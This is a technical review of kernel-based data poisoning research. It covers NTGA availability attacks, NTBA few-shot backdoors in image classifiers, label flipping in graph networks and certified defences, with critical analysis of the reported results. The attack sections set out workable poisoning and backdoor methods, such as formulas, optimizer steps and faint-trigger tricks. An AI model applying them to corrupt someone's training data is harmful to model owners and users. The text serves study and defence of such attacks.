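Yuan and Wu observed this on CIFAR-10 with a fully connected surrogate. In the surrogate's predictions, the poison for $t=\infty$ was the most harmful after about a million training steps. A real network of the same architecture, trained on that poison with early stopping, reached 43.61% accuracy, compared with 49.57% after training on clean data. The poison for $t=4{,}096$ lowered accuracy to 20.63%.

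The training time can also be too short. When $\eta t$ is very small, $1-e^{-\eta\lambda_it}$ is close to $\eta\lambda_it$, and the formula reduces to

$$\mu_t(x)\approx\eta t\sum_j y_j\,K(x,x_j+\delta_j).$$

Each training picture then adds to the score of its own class in proportion to its similarity to $x$. Real networks learn more than this before training stops, so Yuan and Wu warn that a very small $t$ makes the surrogate unrepresentative of them. In the same experiment, the poison for $t=1$ left the network with 36.05% accuracy.

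An attacker can look for a suitable $t$ without training any network, by plotting the surrogate's accuracy on clean images against training time and seeing where a victim would probably stop. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the predicted stopping points agreed well with those of the real fully connected network. For the poisoned datasets they released, however, Yuan and Wu chose the best $t$ "according to the empirical results". Their best figures therefore benefit from some knowledge of how victims responded, which a data owner would not have before publishing the data.

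The choice of $t$ also affects how the poison looks. Small values give simple patterns that vary slowly across the picture, and large values give finer ones. Yuan and Wu relate this to earlier findings that networks learn low-frequency patterns first. On the larger ImageNet photographs, they say the clean and poisoned versions differ only in hue.

### Perturbing the pictures together

Yuan and Wu call the perturbations collaborative because the gradient for each picture passes through $\hat K^{-1}$, which depends on every other training picture. Small changes to many pictures can add up to a large effect on the trained model. In RFA, by contrast, the change to a picture depends only on that picture and on a fixed set of bad weights.

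The matrix inverse and the exponential also make the attack slow, because their computing time grows with the cube of the number of training pictures. Yuan and Wu therefore divide the training set into blocks of $b$ pictures and solve each block separately, as if it were the victim's whole training set. This keeps only the $b\times b$ squares along the diagonal of $\hat K$, so it ignores similarities between pictures in different blocks. Dividing 40,000 pictures into ten blocks of 4,000 cuts the cubic part of the computation by a factor of 100. Several machines can also work on different blocks at once.

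To measure how much this weakens the attack, they varied the block size on CIFAR-10 with the fully connected surrogate and $t=4{,}096$. The table gives the victims' test accuracies and the computing times on one V100 GPU.

| Block size | Fully connected | Fully connected, ReLU | Convolutional | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 49.57% | 54.55% | 78.12% | 91.92% | 92.71% | |
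| 1 | 49.20% | 53.95% | 77.75% | 89.78% | 91.14% | 5.8 seconds |
| 100 | 37.02% | 42.28% | 69.02% | 80.34% | 83.81% | 16.8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 22.84% | 27.85% | 47.33% | 49.61% | 58.40% | 3.5 minutes |
| 4,000 | 20.63% | 25.95% | 36.05% | 39.68% | 47.36% | 34 minutes |

With a block size of 1, the poison had almost no effect. A surrogate that trains on a single picture learns only that picture's class, so its predictions are a poor guide to what a real network learns from the whole dataset. Every increase in block size made the attack stronger against all five victims. Accuracy was still falling between block sizes of 1,000 and 4,000, so even larger blocks might further reduce the accuracy of the convolutional victims.

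Collaboration between the altered pictures may matter less when training time is short. In the small-$t$ formula, the inverse matrix drops out and each altered picture adds its own term to the prediction, so the pictures hardly interact. Yuan and Wu report the effect of block size only for $t=4{,}096$.

They write that NTGA starts to outperform RFA at a block size of about 100 and DeepConfuse at about 1,000. The comparison with RFA holds for all five victims, but at 1,000 NTGA beats DeepConfuse only on the two fully connected networks. NTGA needs blocks of 4,000 to beat DeepConfuse on the convolutional networks too.

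The times in the table appear to be for a single block. Yuan and Wu put the total for NTGA on CIFAR-10 at about five hours, which is close to the 5 hours and 40 minutes that ten blocks of 34 minutes would take. If the times are per block, smaller blocks save less time than they appear to, because there are more of them. Forty blocks of 1,000 pictures would still take 2 hours and 20 minutes on one GPU.

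By the same account, RFA took about ten minutes and DeepConfuse took five to seven days. NTGA is therefore fast only compared with DeepConfuse. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a later measurement, in which NTGA took 5.2 hours and error-maximizing noise took about half an hour under the same conditions.

### The experiments

Yuan and Wu tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10, and 2,600 ImageNet photographs of bulbuls (songbirds) or jellyfish. The budgets were 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet. A budget of 0.3 lets a pixel's grey value change by up to 76 out of 255, which is easy to see on a handwritten digit. The attacker altered the entire training set, as a data owner could. All reported accuracies are averages over five runs.

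NTGA used one of two surrogates. The fully connected surrogate is the mean prediction of infinitely wide networks with five layers. The convolutional surrogate has two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, all infinitely wide. Yuan and Wu left out pooling because the kernel takes too much computation with it. For RFA and DeepConfuse, they used finite-width networks with the same layers. The fully connected network had 512 units per layer, and the convolutional one had 64 channels.

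Two of the five victim models had the same architectures as the finite surrogates, and a third was a fully connected network with ReLU activations. The other two, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, were much deeper convolutional networks and the least like the surrogates. They trained with a changing learning rate, random flips and crops of the images, and cross-entropy instead of squared loss. All these choices break assumptions behind the kernel formula.

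To check the surrogate, Yuan and Wu first compared the accuracy that the fully connected kernel predicts over 10,000 training steps with that of a real network of the same architecture. The two curves stayed close on both clean and poisoned data. The poisoned result matters because a kernel that describes training on ordinary pictures might have failed on pictures altered to exploit it. The check does not cover networks that learn very different features, such as ResNet18.

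### Grey-box results

In the grey-box tests, the victim had the same architecture as the surrogate but different weights. The table gives test accuracies, with the most harmful training time for NTGA in brackets. Yuan and Wu report no DeepConfuse results for the fully connected surrogate.

| Dataset | Victim | Clean | RFA | DeepConfuse | NTGA at its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 96.26% | 74.23% | | 1.20% ($t=512$) |
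| MNIST | Convolutional | 99.49% | 94.92% | 46.21% | 15.64% ($t=64$) |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 49.57% | 37.79% | | 20.63% ($t=4{,}096$) |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 78.12% | 73.80% | 44.84% | 40.52% ($t=8$) |
| ImageNet | Fully connected | 91.60% | 90.20% | | 72.40% ($t=8$) |
| ImageNet | Convolutional | 96.00% | 94.40% | 93.00% | 77.00% ($t=64$) |

NTGA left the victim with the lowest accuracy in all six rows. Hapuarachchi and Xiong write that NTGA outperforms the two baselines in a black-box setting "but not in a gray-box setting", which the original results contradict. The mistake may come from a footnote in which Yuan and Wu say that their grey-box tests favour RFA and DeepConfuse, because the surrogates for those attacks have the victim's exact architecture while NTGA's are infinitely wide.

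NTGA is weaker than DeepConfuse with a poorly chosen training time $t$. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional victim kept 47.64% accuracy with $t=512$ and 65.59% with $t=\infty$, compared with 44.84% under DeepConfuse.

### Black-box results

In the black-box tests, the victim's architecture differed from the surrogate's, but the attacker still had the full training set and clean validation images from the same source. The CIFAR-10 test accuracies with the convolutional surrogate were as follows.

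| Victim | Clean | RFA | DeepConfuse | NTGA, $t=1$ | $t=8$ | $t=64$ | $t=512$ | $t=4{,}096$ | $t=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 49.57% | 41.31% | 32.59% | 28.84% | 28.81% | 29.00% | 26.51% | 25.20% | 33.50% |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 54.55% | 46.87% | 35.06% | 32.77% | 32.11% | 33.05% | 31.06% | 30.06% | 38.47% |
| ResNet18 | 91.92% | 89.54% | 41.10% | 34.74% | 33.29% | 34.92% | 44.75% | 52.51% | 81.45% |
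| DenseNet121 | 92.71% | 90.50% | 54.99% | 43.54% | 37.79% | 40.02% | 50.17% | 59.57% | 83.16% |

NTGA's best result lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 91.92% to 33.29%, compared with 41.10% for DeepConfuse and 89.54% for RFA. The gap between NTGA and DeepConfuse is several times the variation between runs, which was less than two percentage points for both. Random guessing would score 10%, so the poisoned network had still learned something about the real classes, but not enough for most uses.

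ResNet18 and DenseNet121 were most vulnerable at a training time of $t=8$, and the fully connected networks at $t=4{,}096$. Yuan and Wu suggest that convolutional networks learn from images more efficiently, so an attack on them has to take effect earlier. An owner who doesn't know the victim could use $t=8$ with this surrogate, and the victim's accuracy would be less than four percentage points higher than at the training time that hurts it most. At $t=4{,}096$, accuracy would be about 19 points higher than at $t=8$ for ResNet18 and about 22 points higher for DenseNet121.

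This advice does not apply to the fully connected surrogate. With that surrogate, the ReLU network's accuracy was 38.84% at $t=8$ and 25.95% at $t=4{,}096$. The longer training time was also a reasonable choice against ResNet18, whose accuracy was 39.68%, compared with 36.53% at the best setting.

More surprisingly, knowing the victim's type of architecture did not always help the attacker. The smaller convolutional victim kept 40.52% accuracy when the attacker used the matching convolutional surrogate, but only 36.05% with the fully connected one. Yuan and Wu attribute this to the lack of pooling, which made their two surrogates more alike than one would expect from their names.

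The attack did more damage on MNIST, partly because the budget was larger. Poison from the convolutional surrogate lowered the fully connected victim's accuracy from 96.26% to 4.63%, and poison from the fully connected surrogate lowered the ReLU network's from 97.87% to 2.08%. Both are well below the 10% expected from guessing. The convolutional victim retained a higher accuracy of 26.03%.

Yuan and Wu also used kernels as victims, which let them test many more architectures. They computed poison for the five-layer fully connected surrogate and evaluated it on infinitely wide networks with 1,200 other combinations of depth and initial weight variance. The attack worked well across this range, and best when attacker and victim had similar training times. To save computation, they used only 512 training images from each dataset. Because the victims were infinitely wide, the test does not measure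 how well the poison transfers from a kernel to a real network.

The attacker also has to choose the variances of the initial weights and biases, which determine the kernel's values. Yuan and Wu tried four combinations from the range in which such kernels perform best. ResNet18's accuracy on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images ranged from 35.98% to 40.18%, so this choice matters much less than the training time.

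Yuan and Wu attribute the transfer partly to averaging over infinitely many random networks and partly to the smoother loss surface of wide networks. The accuracies alone are not enough to separate these two causes.

### ImageNet and the choice of baselines

NTGA was much weaker on ImageNet. With the convolutional surrogate, ResNet18's accuracy fell from 99.80% to 76.40% and DenseNet121's from 98.40% to 74.00%. The largest drop was with the fully connected surrogate, where the small convolutional network fell from 96.00% to 62.40%. Random guessing between two classes gives 50%, so most of the poisoned models were still fairly good at telling bulbuls from jellyfish. Yuan and Wu write that NTGA makes ResNet18 and DenseNet121 "useless in most practical situations", which fits the CIFAR-10 results but not the ImageNet ones.

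The ImageNet test is also very small. Yuan and Wu took the two classes from Feng and colleagues, who used 100 test pictures, so one percentage point corresponds to a single picture. A task with two classes and 2,600 training pictures is weak evidence of how the attack would perform on a collection with hundreds of classes. Larger collections would need many more blocks, and the computation for each block grows with the cube of its size. On their code page, Yuan and Wu advise users who run out of memory, especially with the convolutional surrogate, to reduce the block size, which weakens the attack.

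NTGA did better than both baselines on ImageNet, but DeepConfuse was much less effective in Yuan and Wu's experiments than in those of Feng and colleagues, who invented it. With the same budget, Feng and colleagues lowered accuracy on the two classes from 88.5% to 54.2%, although the result varied by about 11 points between runs. In Yuan and Wu's grey-box test, DeepConfuse lowered accuracy only from 96.00% to 93.00%. The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

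The surrogate probably explains much of the difference. For the colour photographs, Feng and colleagues used a network with five convolutional layers and pooling. Yuan and Wu ran the released DeepConfuse code with their own smaller network, which has two convolutional layers and no pooling. Using the same layers for every attack is a sensible way to compare methods, but it restricted DeepConfuse to an architecture that they had chosen to keep NTGA's kernel practical to compute. The experiments show that NTGA is stronger when both attacks use that architecture, but not that it is stronger than DeepConfuse with a better surrogate.

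RFA, the only other baseline, was too weak to be a demanding test. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than four percentage points with either surrogate. Yuan and Wu chose these two baselines because they knew of no other efficient clean-label availability attacks on deep networks. The comparison does not include error-minimizing noise, which Huang, Ma and colleagues published the same year.

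## Backdoors, label attacks and robustness proofs computed with tangent kernels

NTGA tries to lower accuracy on all clean pictures and uses the kernel of infinitely wide networks. Other researchers also replace training with a kernel formula but change the goal, the kernel or both. One of them compared several kernels on the same attack and found that the infinite-width kernel did badly.

### A backdoor from a trained network's kernel

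Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, use the formula to plant a backdoor with very few poisoned pictures. The usual method, which they call sampling, is to take random pictures from another class, add the trigger and label them as the target class. In their main example, the trigger is a faint pattern of vertical stripes, and the attacker labels striped trucks "deer" so that the trained network will classify any striped truck as a deer. Their attack, NTBA, instead computes what the poisoned pictures should look like.

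The attacker adds the poisoned pictures $X_p$ to the clean training pictures. Let $\tilde X$ be the combined set and $\tilde Y$ its labels, where every poisoned picture has the target label. The attacker also needs some held-out pictures $T$. Some of these are clean, and the attacker wants the model to classify them correctly. The others carry the trigger, and the attacker wants the model to put them in the target class. If $Z$ holds these desired outputs, NTBA solves

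$$\min_{X_p}\;\tfrac12\,\Big\|K(T,\tilde X)\,K(\tilde X,\tilde X)^{-1}\,\tilde Y-Z\Big\|^2 .$$

The clean pictures in $T$ keep the attack from ruining the model's normal accuracy. Unlike NTGA's objective, this one has no training time, so it describes a network trained to the end. It also sets no limit on how far a poisoned picture may differ from a natural one. The attack has three steps:

1. Train a network with the victim's architecture on the clean data until it converges, and compute its empirical NTK at the final weights.
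2. Choose starting pictures greedily. Add the trigger to every clean training picture, pick the one that would reduce the loss most as a poison, then pick the next one given the first, and so on.
3. Adjust the pixels of the chosen pictures with L-BFGS-B, a standard optimizer that estimates curvature and searches for a good step size.

The greedy choice matters because the problem has many local minima, and the optimizer always converged to one close to its starting images. Hayase and Oh tried simpler optimizers, including gradient descent with momentum, but these either converged very slowly or failed to find good minima.

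For the first step, the attacker needs the victim's architecture and, in the main experiments, the entire clean training set, but not the victim's weights. In Yuan and Wu's terms, this is a grey-box attack. The surrogate and the victim had the same architecture, so the experiments do not test whether the attack transfers to an unknown one.

The attack is also slow. Each kernel value is an inner product of two gradients, each with about ten million entries, and the attacker has to differentiate it again with respect to every pixel of a poisoned picture. Hayase and Oh made this more than five times faster by changing the order of the two derivatives. The optimization still took 5 to 12 hours on four A100 GPUs for a training set of about 8,000 pictures. They name the cubic growth in computing time as the method's main limitation.

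### Results with a handful of pictures

The main victim was a WideResNet-34-5, a large convolutional network, trained to tell trucks from deer in CIFAR-10. Hayase and Oh chose this pair of classes because earlier work had found it relatively hard to backdoor. They removed the network's batch normalization layers because their kernel software did not support them. The table gives the percentage of triggered test images that were classified as the target class.

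| Poisoned pictures | Sampling | NTBA | NTBA, tested on the kernel model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | | |
| 1 | 5.9% | 11.0% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 35.2% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 72.1% | 95.2% |
| 30 | 49.6% | 90.7% | 96.4% |
| 100 | 79.1% | | |
| 300 | 89.3% | | |
| 1,000 | 95.0% | | |

Thirty NTBA images, about 0.4% of the training set, worked slightly better than 300 ordinary triggered ones. The last column shows how much weaker the attack is on a real network than on the kernel. A single poisoned image is almost enough to backdoor the kernel model but has little effect on the network.

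NTBA was weaker with a different trigger, a small checkered patch at a random position. Ten pictures gave 36.0% success, compared with 9.8% for sampling, and 30 gave 65.5%, compared with 20.6%. Hayase and Oh also attacked ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, on two ImageNet classes. When it trained from scratch, one NTBA picture gave 100% success. But one random triggered picture gave 50%, so this network was easy to backdoor even without NTBA.

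In another test, the attacker knew only part of the training and validation data, while the victim trained on everything. With 10 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 96.3% of the time when the attacker knew all the data, 94.7% with three quarters, 78.5% with half and 73.4% with a quarter. The full-data figure should match the 72.1% in the main results for 10 pictures, but it is 24 points higher, and Hayase and Oh do not explain the difference. A mix-up in the number of pictures seems unlikely, since even 30 gave only 90.7%, and the patch trigger gave lower rates. The test suggests that the attack weakens gradually as the attacker knows less, but these success rates are not comparable with those in the main table.

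### The kernel makes the difference

Hayase and Oh then replaced or removed one part of the attack at a time, again with 10 poisoned pictures and the striped trigger. The sampling result from the main experiment is included for comparison.

| Attack | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete NTBA | 72.1% |
| Infinite-width kernel instead of the trained network's | 23.1% |
| Sampling | 21.3% |
| Greedy starting pictures without optimization | 16.2% |
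| Optimization from random noise instead of greedy pictures | 12.0% |
| Kernel of the same network at its random initial weights | 11.3% |

Poisons optimized against the infinite-width kernel, the kind of surrogate NTGA uses, beat ordinary triggered pictures by only 1.8 points. Those optimized against the kernel at random weights did worse than ordinary triggered pictures. Both attacks worked well on the kernel models they were designed for, so the optimization had succeeded. The poisons failed because those kernels were poor models of how the real network trains.

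Hayase and Oh also computed the kernel at various points during training. The attack's success rose sharply with a kernel computed after one pass through the data, and kept improving with later kernels until the network had converged. This agrees with Fort and colleagues, who found that a network's kernel changes most in the first few passes. A backdoor made from 10 pictures apparently depends on features that the network has learned from data, which the infinite-width kernel lacks.

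Such a kernel may be enough for NTGA to do so much damage to real networks because NTGA needs a less accurate surrogate than NTBA does. NTGA alters every training picture and benefits from any error the victim makes, so it can succeed even if the surrogate is wrong about many individual predictions. NTBA has to make ten pictures outweigh thousands of clean ones and push triggered inputs into one particular class. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by computing NTGA with a trained network's kernel in the same experiment.

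The ablation covers one architecture, one pair of classes and one trigger, and Hayase and Oh don't report variation between runs. The 1.8-point difference could therefore be chance, but the 49-point gap between the trained and infinite-width kernels is harder to dismiss. That gap also bears on Yuan and Wu's suggestion that NTGA transfers partly because its kernel averages over infinitely many random networks. Averaging may have helped here too, since the infinite-width kernel did better than the kernel of one random network, but training the network helped far more.

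### What one poison does to a prediction

For a kernel model, the effect of adding one poisoned picture has an exact formula. Let $f$ be the model trained on the clean data, $x_p$ the poisoned picture with label $y_p$, and $x_a$ a test picture with the trigger. Define

$$r(x,x')=K(x,x')-K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x'),$$

which is the similarity between two inputs that the clean training data do not account for. In a Gaussian process with kernel $K$, it is the posterior covariance. Hayase and Oh's formula then becomes

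$$f_{\text{new}}(x_a)-f(x_a)=\frac{r(x_a,x_p)}{r(x_p,x_p)}\,\big(y_p-f(x_p)\big).$$

The shift in the test prediction is an alignment ratio times the gap between the poison's label and the clean model's prediction for the poisoned picture, not the test picture. Suppose that trucks are $-1$ and deer are $+1$, and that the clean model predicts $-1$ for both the poisoned truck and the triggered test truck. The poison's false label is $+1$, so the gap is 2. With an alignment ratio of 0.8, the prediction for the test truck moves from $-1$ to $-1+0.8\times2=+0.6$, and the backdoor works. With a ratio of 0.2, it moves only to $-0.6$, and the model still classifies the picture as a truck.

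The formula also explains why NTBA usually made the trigger fainter in the poisoned training pictures. At a clean training picture, $r$ is zero. For a poisoned picture close to a clean one, the numerator of the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the size $s$ of the change, and the denominator grows with $s^2$, so the ratio is roughly proportional to $1/s$. If a full-strength trigger gives a ratio of 0.2, a trigger at a quarter of that strength gives about 0.8, enough to flip the prediction in the example. Intuitively, the model has to give two nearly identical pictures opposite labels, so its output must change sharply in response to the small difference between them. The full trigger then changes the output even more.

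The optimized pictures fit this account. Their changes resembled the test trigger at lower amplitude, and the amplitude was lowest when the attacker had the fewest poisons. With more poisons, each can cover the test pictures it aligns with best, so it doesn't need such a high ratio. In the patch attack, the optimizer left the trigger at full strength in some pictures, which Hayase and Oh suggest may partly explain the attack's weaker results.

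Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies many nearly identical poisons and includes a penalty on complicated solutions. Let $m$ poisons sit at one point with label $y_p$, let $k_p$ be that point's kernel value with itself and $k_a$ its kernel value with the triggered test input. If the poisons dominate the change at the test input, the prediction shifts by

$$y_p\,\frac{k_a\,m}{c+k_p\,m},$$

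where $c$ is the strength of the penalty times the number of training samples. With $k_a=k_p=y_p=1$ and $c=10$, one poison shifts the prediction by 0.09, ten shift it by 0.5 and a hundred by 0.91. Extra poisons soon add little. The penalty also limits how much an attacker gains from a fainter trigger, because the denominator no longer shrinks to zero.

Granziol mainly asks whether a defender can detect the attack from the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. With a Gaussian-shaped kernel of length scale $\ell$, a poison at distance $d$ from the triggered test input adds curvature of $d^2/\ell^4$ times the squared shift. Moving the poison ten times closer therefore cuts the curvature a hundredfold for the same shift. In experiments with 110-layer residual networks, attacks worked at smaller shares of poison than were needed for the curvature to reveal the trigger. Granziol calls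 kernel regression an exact model of wide networks, but this calculation uses a kernel that does not come from a network, and kernels differ greatly in how easily a few poisons affect them.

### Comparison with the Laplace kernel

To test this, Hayase and Oh ran NTBA's optimization on the Laplace kernel,

$$K(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|/\sigma},$$

which falls towards zero as two inputs move apart. Starting from random pictures, one poison gave 100% attack success on the NTK model, measured on the pictures used in the optimization. Ten poisons gave only 11% on the Laplace model. Clean accuracy was 93% for both, so the Laplace kernel did not resist the attack by being a worse classifier.

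They attribute this to the different ranges of the two kernels. A poison affects a Laplace model only nearby, whereas the NTK can grow with distance. In the one-hidden-layer ReLU network from the earlier example, for instance, doubling the length of one input doubles its kernel value with every other input. The two kernels are much more alike for inputs of equal length.

A small artificial dataset shows the effect. Its 402 clean points lie along two parallel lines, each 200 units long, with one line for each class. The trigger moves a point by 1 unit in a third direction, in which the clean data don't vary. The attacker adds one mislabelled poison at the middle of one line. With the Laplace kernel and the best position for the poison, the trigger flipped the prediction for a single point, and the poison had a negligible effect beyond 10 units. With the NTK, the attacker placed the poison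 a millionth of a unit from a clean point, and the trigger flipped the predictions for the whole line. Hayase and Oh conjecture that the NTK's long range explains why real networks are so easy to backdoor. The toy example is consistent with this, but it uses an infinite-width kernel, which was a poor model of their real network in the ablation.

### Flipping labels in graphs

An attacker who changes labels instead of inputs can compute the kernel once, because it does not depend on the labels. The prediction $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}Y$ is then a weighted sum of the labels with fixed weights, and the attacker only has to find which labels to flip.

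*Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) uses this against graph neural networks (GNNs). A GNN classifies linked items, called nodes, such as research papers that cite one another. Each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours. Usually only a few nodes have labels, so a few false labels can do a lot of damage. In Cora-ML, a standard citation dataset, there are 140 training nodes among 2,810.

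As a surrogate for the victim, Lingam and colleagues use either a common GNN with its non-linear steps removed or a model based on the NTK of an infinitely wide GNN. Both give predictions that are linear in the labels, which turns the bilevel problem into a mixed-integer linear program. Its objective and constraints are linear, but some variables must be whole numbers because each label is either flipped or not. Such programs can take exponential time to solve, but Lingam and colleagues proved that this one has a whole-number solution even when that requirement is dropped, so ordinary linear programming solves it. If the attacker flips labels between only two classes, the solution has an explicit formula.

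They report that their new attacks were up to about 8 percentage points stronger than the best earlier one. This figure covers all their attacks, including some that use no kernel. Their most striking result, a fall in accuracy from 81.27% to 64.36% after a single flipped label, came from trying every possible flip on a tiny version of Cora-ML, without using the NTK. In the main setting, the attacker knows the whole graph and the true labels of all nodes, including the test nodes. The attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, but still knows much more than a data owner normally would.

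They also found that earlier papers had overstated how well their attacks worked by giving the victim model unrealistic settings, such as default training parameters chosen for clean labels. Correcting these flaws reduced the measured damage by about 9 points on average. One attack that had been presented as the best then did no better than random label flips at two of the tested budgets. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026), a paper on defences, still describes label poisoning of graphs as underexplored.

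Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) use the NTK for adversarial examples, so their attack alters the test input, not the training data.

### From attacks to proofs

If the worst possible poison within a budget fails, then no poison within that budget works, and a proof of this is called a robustness certificate. Unlike an attack, a certificate requires the true worst case or a bound on it, and gradient ascent provides neither.

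In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) solve this by choosing a different loss. An infinitely wide network trained with the soft-margin loss reaches the same solution as a support vector machine that uses the network's NTK. The support vector machine's training problem is convex, so its KKT conditions can replace the training step, much as in the early attacks on convex models. This gives a single optimization problem, which they rewrite as a mixed-integer linear program. Solvers for such programs return an optimal solution and a proof that it is optimal.

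The QPCert certificate covers attackers who change the features of some nodes, and backdoor attackers, who may change the test node too. Feature changes alter the kernel in complicated ways, so QPCert uses an upper and a lower limit for each kernel value. The solver's search may then include combinations of kernel values that no real attack could produce. If QPCert certifies a prediction, that prediction is safe for the infinitely wide network. However, the certificate is incomplete, meaning that it may fail to certify a prediction even when no attack would succeed.

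For flipped labels, the certificate can be exact, because a label is either $1$ or $-1$ and the product of such a number with a bounded variable can be written exactly with linear inequalities. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, use this in LabelCert, which computes an exact certificate for an infinitely wide network. Its computing time can grow exponentially with the number of labelled samples.

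In their two-class version of Cora-ML, the training set had 20 labelled nodes, so a 5% budget allowed one label flip. At this budget, the most robust GNN kept 79.1% of its test predictions both correct and provably safe, while a network that ignored the links between nodes kept only 22.7%. At 20%, or four flips, none of the networks had any provably safe predictions left. This is a harsh test because the attacker may choose different flips for every test node. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also tested a setting where the attacker must choose one set of flips for the whole test set, as in a real attack. Each GNN they plotted then kept more than 40% of its predictions under four flips. They also found that robustness often levelled off at medium budgets, which they could not explain.

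### Certifying larger datasets

LabelCert can handle a few hundred labelled samples at most. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, found a case in which the computation is easy. If the support vector machine is regularized strongly enough, every training sample gets the same weight whatever its label, and the prediction is just the sign of

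$$\sum_i y_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

Flipping a label reverses the sign of one term in the sum. Suppose a test input belongs to class $+1$ and the terms are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and $-0.2$, which sum to 1.5. The attacker does best by flipping the largest positive terms first. One flip lowers the sum to 0.5 and a second lowers it to $-0.5$. The prediction is therefore safe against any one flip but not against every pair. Sorting the terms gives the exact number of flips the prediction can withstand, and a related argument covers more than two classes.

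Mohgaonkar and colleagues used this method, ScaLabelCert, to certify some test predictions on CIFAR-10 against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. An exact certificate at this scale is new, but the classifier is very different from an ordinary image network. A separate network, SimCLR, first turns the images into features without using labels. The certified network takes these features as input and has one hidden layer of infinite width with no non-linear activation. Apart from any bias terms, its NTK is proportional to the inner product of two images' feature vectors, so the certified part is in effect a linear classifier.

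Strong regularization simplifies it further. The sum above is the same as NTGA's small-$t$ formula. As Yuan and Wu warned, that formula represents real networks poorly. Mohgaonkar and colleagues argue that strong regularization makes sense for a defender because it reduces the influence of any one label, and they report that accuracy remains competitive. The certificate is valid for the model they chose, but it is little evidence about the robustness of a conventionally trained ResNet18.

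### Which networks the proofs cover

All three certificates hold with certainty only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the difference between its output and the kernel model's is at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt w$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. Without the constant, this bound is about 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million. A prediction far from the decision boundary can remain safe despite such a difference, but one close to it may not. The exact certificates are also no longer exact if the network is not wide enough. The equivalence also requires the specified loss and training that keeps the kernel constant, so it excludes the learned features on which NTBA depends.

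An older approach works for ordinary finite networks because it doesn't model training. The defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains a network on each and classifies inputs by the networks' vote. One flipped label can affect only the network whose part contains it. If 100 networks vote and the correct class beats the runner-up by 60 votes to 39, 10 flips cannot change the outcome. The guarantee applies only to the group of networks as a whole, and it assumes that a single flip always changes a network's vote.

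Mohgaonkar and colleagues replaced this pessimistic assumption with a kernel certificate for each part. With kernel regression on CIFAR-10, the vote then withstood a median of 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. The voting networks are again infinitely wide in this version, so the tighter guarantee lacks the older method's main advantage.

Voting is harder to apply to graphs, since they have few labels to divide. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that splitting Cora-ML into 281 parts would leave an average of four labelled nodes in each, although there are seven classes. Their method fills in the missing labels with predictions from a model trained on the same part, and missing links in a similar way. It works with any GNN architecture and doesn't use the NTK.

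## Which poisons transfer to unknown models, and why

To measure transfer, researchers compute a poison on one model (the surrogate), train other models (the victims) on the poisoned data from random initial weights, and test them on clean images. They train the same victims on clean data to see how much accuracy the poison removed. They also train a victim with the surrogate's architecture on the poisoned data. Without that result, they couldn't tell a weak poison from a strong one that transfers badly.

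Raw drops in accuracy can still mislead, because some victims have less accuracy to lose. A fairer measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives,

$$s=\frac{A_{\text{poisoned}}-1/c}{A_{\text{clean}}-1/c},$$

where the two $A$s are test accuracies and $c$ is the number of classes. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, computed error-minimizing noise on a ResNet-18 and added it to all of CIFAR-10. A new ResNet-18 then reached 24.17% instead of 94.45%, so $s$ was 0.17. For a DenseNet-121 it was 0.18, so the noise lost almost nothing in transfer. For a fully connected network with two layers, accuracy fell from 56.15% to 32.50% and $s$ was 0.49.

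For NTGA, with its infinitely wide surrogate, the grey-box tests are the nearest equivalent to a same-architecture result.

### Early findings about surrogates

According to Yuan and Wu, two papers found that availability attacks computed on convex models do not transfer to deep networks (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017; Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019). Lu, Kamath and Yu's weak results with a logistic-regression surrogate are consistent with this.

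Demontis and colleagues' paper, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, relates transfer to three factors: how well the surrogate's gradient aligns with the victim's, how complex the surrogate is, and how vulnerable the victim is in the first place. A small calculation shows how alignment and vulnerability differ. Let $g_S$ and $g_V$ be the gradients of the validation loss with respect to the poison, for the surrogate and the victim. With a small budget, the attacker's best choice is $\delta=\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g_S)$, which raises the victim's loss by about

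$$\epsilon\sum_i\text{sign}(g_{S,i})\,g_{V,i}.$$

Suppose that only three pixel values matter, with surrogate gradient $g_S=(3,-2,1)$ and victim gradient $g_V=(2,-1,-1)$. The victim's loss rises by $2\epsilon$, half the $4\epsilon$ that an attacker who knew the victim would have achieved, because the gradients are imperfectly aligned. A victim with gradient $(20,-10,-10)$ is equally aligned with the surrogate, but its loss rises by $20\epsilon$ because it is ten times as sensitive.

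Complexity matters because a very flexible surrogate has a loss that changes sharply with the data. Its gradient then depends partly on the particular weights it happened to learn, which no victim shares. But poison made with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, still failed on deep networks. A stable gradient helps little if changes in that direction barely affect the victim.
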